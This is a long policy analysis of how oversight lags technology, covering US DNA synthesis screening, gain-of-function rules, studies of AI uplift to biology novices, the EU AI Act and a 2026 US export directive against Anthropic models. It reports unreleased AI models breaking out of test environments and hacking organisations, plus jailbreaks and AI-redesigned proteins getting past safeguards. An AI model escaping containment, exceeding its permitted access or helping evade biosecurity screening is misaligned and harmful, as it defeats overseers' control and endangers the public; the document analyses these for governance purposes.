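NSTM-6 sets stricter rules for benchtop machines than the 2024 framework, which covered their sale. Under NSTM-6, the machine must block any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. This moves the check from the sale to each use, which makes sense because a machine may work for years and change hands.

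NIST has the largest job. It writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern (those linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and the method for identifying them, and tests both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, so the change adds verification by someone other than the regulated party. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, counts the change as real progress.

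Penalties fall on the buyer. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A false statement of compliance can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government. These terms give a university strong reasons to police its staff, but a supplier that fails to screen mainly risks losing its certificate and its federally funded customers.

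### Who is left out

A private company, a privately funded laboratory or a hobbyist can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. The policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but, as NTI points out, includes no way to enforce this. A supplier that sells to both private customers and customers the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening when its rivals don't.

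王 also reports the doubts of two other specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague and expected it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may, but need not, offer to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. Her broader objection is that a dangerous pathogen need not come from synthetic DNA, so screening should not crowd out spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

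The form of the policy creates two weaknesses. NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Endy was unsure whether the money would arrive in time for the work due within 340 days. And because NSTM-6 is an executive policy, a later president can replace it, as Trump replaced Biden's 2024 framework. The first duties of that framework had applied for only nine days when Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. Suppliers will probably take this history into account when deciding whether to invest in better screening.

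Congress could deal with both the gap and the instability. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026, with the backing of Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a testing ground for biosecurity tools at NIST and order a review of gaps in federal authority. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk describes a House proposal by August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, apparently this one, as narrower than the Senate's.

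Both bills were still pending on 12 November 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and get the combined bill passed early in the next Congress. NTI also wants binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. If Congress met that timetable, private buyers would face a binding rule in about 2028, 26 years after the poliovirus result.

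Mandatory screening has ample support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in the trade magazine, reports that an open letter of 3 June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. The AI executives' endorsement is useful, but it was easy to give because synthesis companies would bear most of the burden and AI developers almost none. Major American synthesis companies have also endorsed a law for the whole market. They already screen, so the law would mainly affect their less careful competitors. Hopkins accordingly lists regulatory capture, in which firms steer their own regulator, among the risks, alongside congressional gridlock.

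Even a law covering the whole American market would leave out foreign suppliers. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread anyway, since foreign firms that want American customers would have to meet them. That would work better for large exporters than for small suppliers that serve only their home market.

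How much screening is enough is partly a matter of judgement. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the targets that Sentinel Bio, a charitable funder, has set for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. These targets are ambitious for an industry, but screening differs from most safety rules because a determined buyer needs only one lax supplier. The funder therefore also wants policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is sensible for security, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge whether screening is working.

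### The July 2026 policy on risky research

Besides screening, which controls materials, the United States has a policy on which experiments the government will fund, and it rewrote that policy in July 2026. Under the earlier rules, whether an experiment needed extra review depended mainly on whether it involved a listed pathogen. The new policy covers work with any biological agent if the work could produce certain outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, and could significantly harm society. It calls such work "dangerous gain-of-function research" and bars federal funding for it.

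According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions must train researchers every year, appoint a responsible official, and assess all their proposed and current life-science research, including work that nobody had thought risky. A project that might fall under the ban can still get funding after further review, which includes review by an independent, government-wide body. The penalties resemble those of NSTM-6 and include the loss of federal funds for up to five years. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers that AI adds, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

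A list is easy to apply, because a researcher can look up a pathogen in a minute and two universities will give the same answer. But it covers only what was known when it was last updated, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Rules that depend on a technical definition have the same problem. Francek (2026), in *The use of AI in biotechnology is changing faster than the rules*, gives the example of a mushroom that scientists had edited to keep it from turning brown. It fell outside the US Department of Agriculture's oversight because it did not meet the department's definition of a regulated article. The mushroom was probably harmless, but the definition would have let a riskier product through for the same reason.

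A test of consequences also covers new organisms, so it should shorten the lag when something unforeseen turns up. But it requires somebody to predict what an experiment could produce before anyone has done it, which is the Collingridge dilemma in a single grant application. Two committees may reasonably disagree, and the institution making the first assessment also wants the grant, which gives it a reason to understate the risk. The penalties create the opposite incentive, and a cautious university may turn down useful work on vaccines because it cannot rule out a bad result.

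The two 2026 policies share a larger omission, because a company that takes no federal life-science funding can remain outside both. Both get their force from federal money, although the research policy also makes institutions monitor some work that they pay for from other sources. NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA used the same approach, which the executive branch can adopt quickly, and had the same gap.

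### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

How much these gaps matter depends partly on how many people could do harm with what they bought. Biologists have long relied on laboratory work being hard to learn from a book. If large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can coach a beginner through it, safety depends more on controlling materials. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether they can, and the results appear to conflict.

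*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 worked with the internet alone and 77 with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Both groups attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

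Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

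This is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, and because so few did, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also left out much of what a real attempt would involve, since participants had a working laboratory and its supplies, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. AI companies also had an interest in the result. Their association, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

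*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study done entirely on computers. Researchers from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit SecureBio gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting risky information from the models despite the safeguards.

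The multiple makes the beginners sound more competent than they were. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts their accuracy at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. On one demanding virology test, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, leading experts 22 per cent, and recent models working alone between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. So the beginners often got worse results with the models than the models achieved alone, and better use of the same software could have produced a larger effect.

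The two results are compatible, since answering a question about an experiment is different from doing one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets the wider evidence similarly, reporting mixed findings overall and larger gains on digital tasks than on physical ones. A reanalysis of the Active Site trial makes it less certain that the need for manual skill protects us.

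Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, many people in the AI group had failed at a planning step that needed no manual skill, often after wrong advice from a model. Of the 60 who requested materials, only 29 took a workable plan into the laboratory, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. That is a high rate for people with so little training, although those without a workable plan might have failed at the bench even with one. The models of 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. SecureBio took part in both this reanalysis and the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the two are not wholly independent.

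The British government's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. It found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that beginners in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Without the sample sizes and failure rates, this is hard to weigh against a published trial. A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), used a similar comparison, but Hong and colleagues consider such pilots too small and short to fill the gap.

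On balance, AI in mid-2025 helped beginners a good deal with planning and perhaps a little with practical work, and the practical help has probably grown since. The uncertainty shows how slowly such effects are recognized. Participants in Active Site's trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out six months later. The explanation for them did not come until November 2026, when the models in the trial were more than a year out of date.

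Automation may eventually make a beginner's lack of manual laboratory skill matter less. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that people still had to keep the laboratory running. The rules on biological research were not written with such laboratories in mind, and Stuff adds that the rules on AI do not specifically address its use in biology. However, the owner of a robotic laboratory could check customers as a synthesis company does.

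### When the sequence is new

AI also affects what experts can make. On 6 August 2026, *Science* published a study in which researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Earlier tools mostly proposed single proteins, but this study shows that a model can propose a complete genome that works. The result does not establish that AI can design a virus that would cause an epidemic.

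This creates a problem for screening, because most screening software compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. The method works well for anything copied from nature, since related organisms inherit similar sequences and similar sequences usually do similar things. But two proteins can do the same job even if their sequences have little in common. Evolution has produced only a small fraction of the possible sequences, and a design model can propose others. The less a design resembles anything in the database, the weaker the lack of a match is as evidence that the design is safe.

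Researchers demonstrated the weakness in another *Science* study, in October 2025. In computer tests, some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the screening software that suppliers used. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. They told the software's makers, who wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared. This response was faster than any in the 25-year history of the screening rules, since a software company can change its product without legislation. It was also voluntary, and somebody still has to pay for the next update and make sure that suppliers install it. The authority NIST gains under NSTM-6 to test suppliers will be useful mainly for checking that they have.

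The more ambitious answer is to screen for function, meaning what a sequence would do, whatever it looks like. The stricter standard that Ram expected in October 2026 would have moved suppliers toward this, but suppliers were still waiting for guidance on how to meet it. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. According to Stuff, the Senate bill does not yet address this.

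Predicting a sequence's function is hard, and software tuned to miss few threats will raise many false alarms. If one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, a supplier would face about 10,000 false alarms for each real threat, and a person would have to look into every one. If the sequence is new, that person can't resolve the alarm by looking up the organism it came from. They can only consider who the customer is and what the material is for. Edward You recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that the drafters of the original guidance had made the least progress on this question.

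## How AI oversight has kept up: slow statutes and fast orders

The European Union and the United States have both acted on the risks of frontier models, but in nearly opposite ways. The EU spent more than five years writing a statute and preparing to enforce it. The US government has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 it sent a company a private letter under export law, and the company switched off its two most powerful models three days after releasing them.

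### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and placed most duties on "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it did not fit properly into the draft's categories.

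National governments began to discuss the omission later in 2021. In December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, they agreed on a negotiating position that included general-purpose AI. The European Parliament added its own duties in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, which put the whole law in doubt for some weeks.

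The compromise of December 2023 sets two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure that the Commission can change without a new law. The legislators' first draft was outdated before anyone voted on it, and they added this way to revise the rule only afterwards.

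The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the current dates.

| Stage | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 40 |
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 46 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | 52 |
| Power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | 64 |
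| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 80 |
| Duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 88 |

The rules on general-purpose models took effect more than two years ahead of the high-risk rules, which the Commission had originally set out to write. The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due. According to its recitals, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. These are delays in implementation, and they have little to do with software for ranking job applicants developing faster than legislators could respond.

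The postponement also creates a gap in coverage that may last beyond the delay. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin falls under them only if its maker later changes the design significantly, though separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements.

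Other changes were smaller. Companies with existing AI generators got four more months to add machine-readable marks to their output, and governments got until August 2027 to set up supervised test environments, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The EU kept the original schedule for the duties on general-purpose models. It also banned AI systems made to produce intimate images of people without their consent, and gave wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models. These powers include inspections and continuing penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

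Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start date does not reduce those demands.

### The first investigations and the research exemption

The AI Office already faced a difficult case when it gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that unreleased models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

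Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies from Europe, America and China. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the hacks. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January, though a spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applies.

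That is uncertain because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the drafters had in mind trials that a company plans, and these models escaped by themselves. The Commission told MLex (2026) in September that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October an official gave a different test, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Under that test, the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

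If the October test means that the law covers an experiment only after it goes wrong, the AI Office can punish poor containment but cannot require better containment beforehand. This gap is widest for models that a company never releases. It is smaller for models that are later released, because the duty to manage systemic risk covers their whole life, including development.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had tried to reconcile the relevant provisions before the hacks. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. On this reading, the Act covers a model once a company's staff start to use it in their work. It exempts the research before that point, and any model that the company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A model that staff also use to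 draft contracts would not qualify for the second exemption. But the definition refers to use "in the Union", so a company whose staff use the model only in California could still dispute that it applies.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents case by case does not give enough legal certainty. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, understated the AI Office's powers when he said in the same article that it could not keep a model off the European market and could at most impose fines. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that refuses. Scannell is right, though, that withdrawing a model achieves little once people can download it elsewhere.

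### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without a government licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

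The two sides disagree about why this was necessary. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards). Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon.

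In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic objected that applying this standard to all developers would stop almost all new releases, since none can make a model proof against every jailbreak.

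Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted the models back on sale, but the tests address the right question, which is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already get. Anthropic also conceded that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, so the company and the government had no shared standard for judging this one.

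On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refused more innocent programming requests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic also agreed to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

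On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to, without sending a letter. The administration approved the partners, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The general release followed on 9 July, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. Because OpenAI had complied with a request, it had no order to challenge in court.

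### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the restriction applied to foreigners of every nationality.

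It is harder to say whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the code, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service the rules do not cover.

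The government could reply that a rival can question a model enough to train another on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the comparison with existing rules does not help Commerce. Under those rules, giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

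Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legal basis is at least plausible. Commerce might treat some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for an attack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it.

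Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Because the case ended before the court answered the question, Commerce could use the same theory again.

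### American law at the end of 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, which helps explain why Commerce relied on export controls. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous and to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors and members of both parties objected. By June 2026 the effort to limit state regulation had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

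The draft in that title came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

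In November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Like the DNA screening bills, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, but they have not agreed on which committee should handle AI. Over the summer, the administration settled the details of cybersecurity tests for AI models. The tests are voluntary, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*.

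For now, the only American statutes written specifically for frontier safety are state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 shows that a statute need not take five years. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Even counting from a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the process took about two years. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. It states that last duty explicitly, while lawyers are still trying to find it in the EU's Act. SB 53 passed faster partly because it requires less, and the state can seek fines but cannot stop a release.

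### Acting fast and having rules

| | EU AI Act | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 64 months from the proposal to the power to fine, then at least four more to a formal investigation | Three days from the models' release to their shutdown |
| Published reasons | The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine | Commerce sent a private letter without specific evidence; Bloomberg published it four days later |
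| Appeal | The company can answer the findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine | Export law exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review, so a challenger must argue that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution |
| Predictability | Published duties and dates, though the EU moved some dates at the last moment | No published test for when a model is too dangerous |
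| Coverage | All general-purpose models on the EU market, with a dispute over those in testing | Two models from one company, for users everywhere |

The directive took effect quickly in part because of conditions that officials cannot count on. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, had found the jailbreak, so the government did not have to. The models ran on servers that Anthropic could control, and the company obeyed at once. Commerce could not have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. It also could not have given the same order to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

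The letter also closed the governance lag only briefly. It covered two named models for 18 days, and once Commerce withdrew it, no binding federal rule applied to the next model with the same abilities. According to Anthropic's tests, its competitors offered those abilities to customers throughout. If Sacks is right, Commerce stopped a serious danger faster than the EU's procedure could have, but the public would still depend on officials to notice the next danger and choose to act again. Because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, some observers suspected that the government had singled it out, and without a published standard the government could not easily show otherwise.

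The first step of the joint argument, that AI changes faster than oversight institutions respond, is therefore too broad. A government can respond within days if it can stretch an older power to cover the case. Governments have been much slower to create standing rules that apply to every developer and can be contested by them. In the EU, much of that delay came after legislators had finished their work.

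A statute can also include an emergency power. Under American drug law, the health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a medicine that is an imminent hazard, but must then give the manufacturer a prompt hearing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something similar for AI days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

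## How competition weakens oversight

The third step of the joint argument is that competition penalises restraint. At worst, this leads to a race to the bottom, in which each company drops a safeguard because being the only one to keep it would put it at a disadvantage, though all would be better off if all kept it. Companies seldom ask for a regulator that could block their own products. When one does, as Anthropic's chief executive did in June 2026, a common reason is that the regulator would bind its rivals too.

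### Two DNA suppliers

Suppose two suppliers of synthetic DNA share a market, and each decides whether to screen its orders. The table shows invented yearly profits, with the first supplier's profit listed first.

| | Second supplier screens | Second supplier skips |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier screens | 100, 100 | 70, 120 |
| First supplier skips | 120, 70 | 90, 90 |

A supplier that skips screening saves money and wins customers who want their orders quickly. If its competitor also skips screening, neither takes customers from the other, and both lose some business because buyers trust the industry less.

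If the second supplier screens, the first earns 120 by skipping and 100 by screening. If the second skips, the first earns 90 by skipping and 70 by screening. Skipping earns 20 more either way, so both skip and earn 90, although each would earn 100 if both screened. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to screen doesn't help, because a supplier that fully trusted its rival to screen would still earn more by skipping.

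An expected penalty of p for skipping screening reduces the earnings of 120 and 90 to 120 − p and 90 − p. Once p exceeds 20, screening is the better choice whatever the other supplier does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 200, which is more than a supplier earns in a year. If the threat works, both suppliers screen, pay no fine, and earn 100 each.

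Now suppose that skipping alone pays only 95, because large pharmaceutical customers refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A supplier now does better by screening if it is sure its rival will screen, but it will still skip if it expects its rival to skip. This is called an assurance problem. If q is the probability that the rival screens, screening pays 70 + 30q on average and skipping pays 90 + 5q, so screening pays more only when q is above 80 per cent. An inspector whose reports both suppliers believe would be enough to give them that confidence, so no fine is necessary.

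Rivals who compete year after year can sometimes keep a standard without an inspector, even with the original payoffs. If each supplier screens until the other cheats and then stops screening for good, a supplier that cheats gains 20 once and loses 10 in every later year, so cheating doesn't pay as long as it values next year's profit at two thirds or more of this year's. This may partly explain why many suppliers have long followed the common protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, without a law requiring them to. But the arrangement works only if suppliers notice cheating and expect to stay in business.

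Jason Gammack runs one of these suppliers, Ansa Biotechnologies. He writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and that a supplier that skips it may win the order. He wants Congress to impose one national standard with audits and penalties. NSTM-6 does this only for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding. A supplier facing the payoffs in the table would make the same request as Gammack, but so would one that wanted to raise its competitors' costs.

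The table omits the effects on everyone else. Most victims of an epidemic that began with an unscreened order would be neither suppliers nor customers. If skipping screening earned each supplier 105, neither would ask for a rule requiring screening, but the public would need one just as much.

### A race that somebody wins

The two suppliers can go on competing indefinitely. Many people think AI is different, because the first developer of a sufficiently powerful system might stay ahead permanently. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of such a contest.

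In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but when μ is small, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

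The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams choose the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the chance that such a win ends in disaster is now higher by ε. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. This probability rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as capability matters more.

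The model has two further versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
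| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the lead is Δ and the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, the second team gains by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, and takes complete precautions only if its lead is at least e.

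Adding competitors can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These figures aren't forecasts, because nobody knows μ or e. The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that teams know exactly how great the danger is, and that each increase in safety slows a team by a fixed amount. Real teams may underestimate the danger and take even less care. But some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, so it slows a team little or not at all. The model also assumes that teams can't make binding agreements and face no regulator, so it describes what oversight would have to change but not how well oversight would work.

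Later models changed the finish line and who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers must complete a number of steps to win. Taking precautions costs extra and slows a developer down, and a setback hurts only the developer that skipped them. When the finish is near, developers who ignore safety win and leave society worse off. When it is distant, society can sometimes benefit from more risk-taking, so a safety rule imposed in all conditions would do harm in some.

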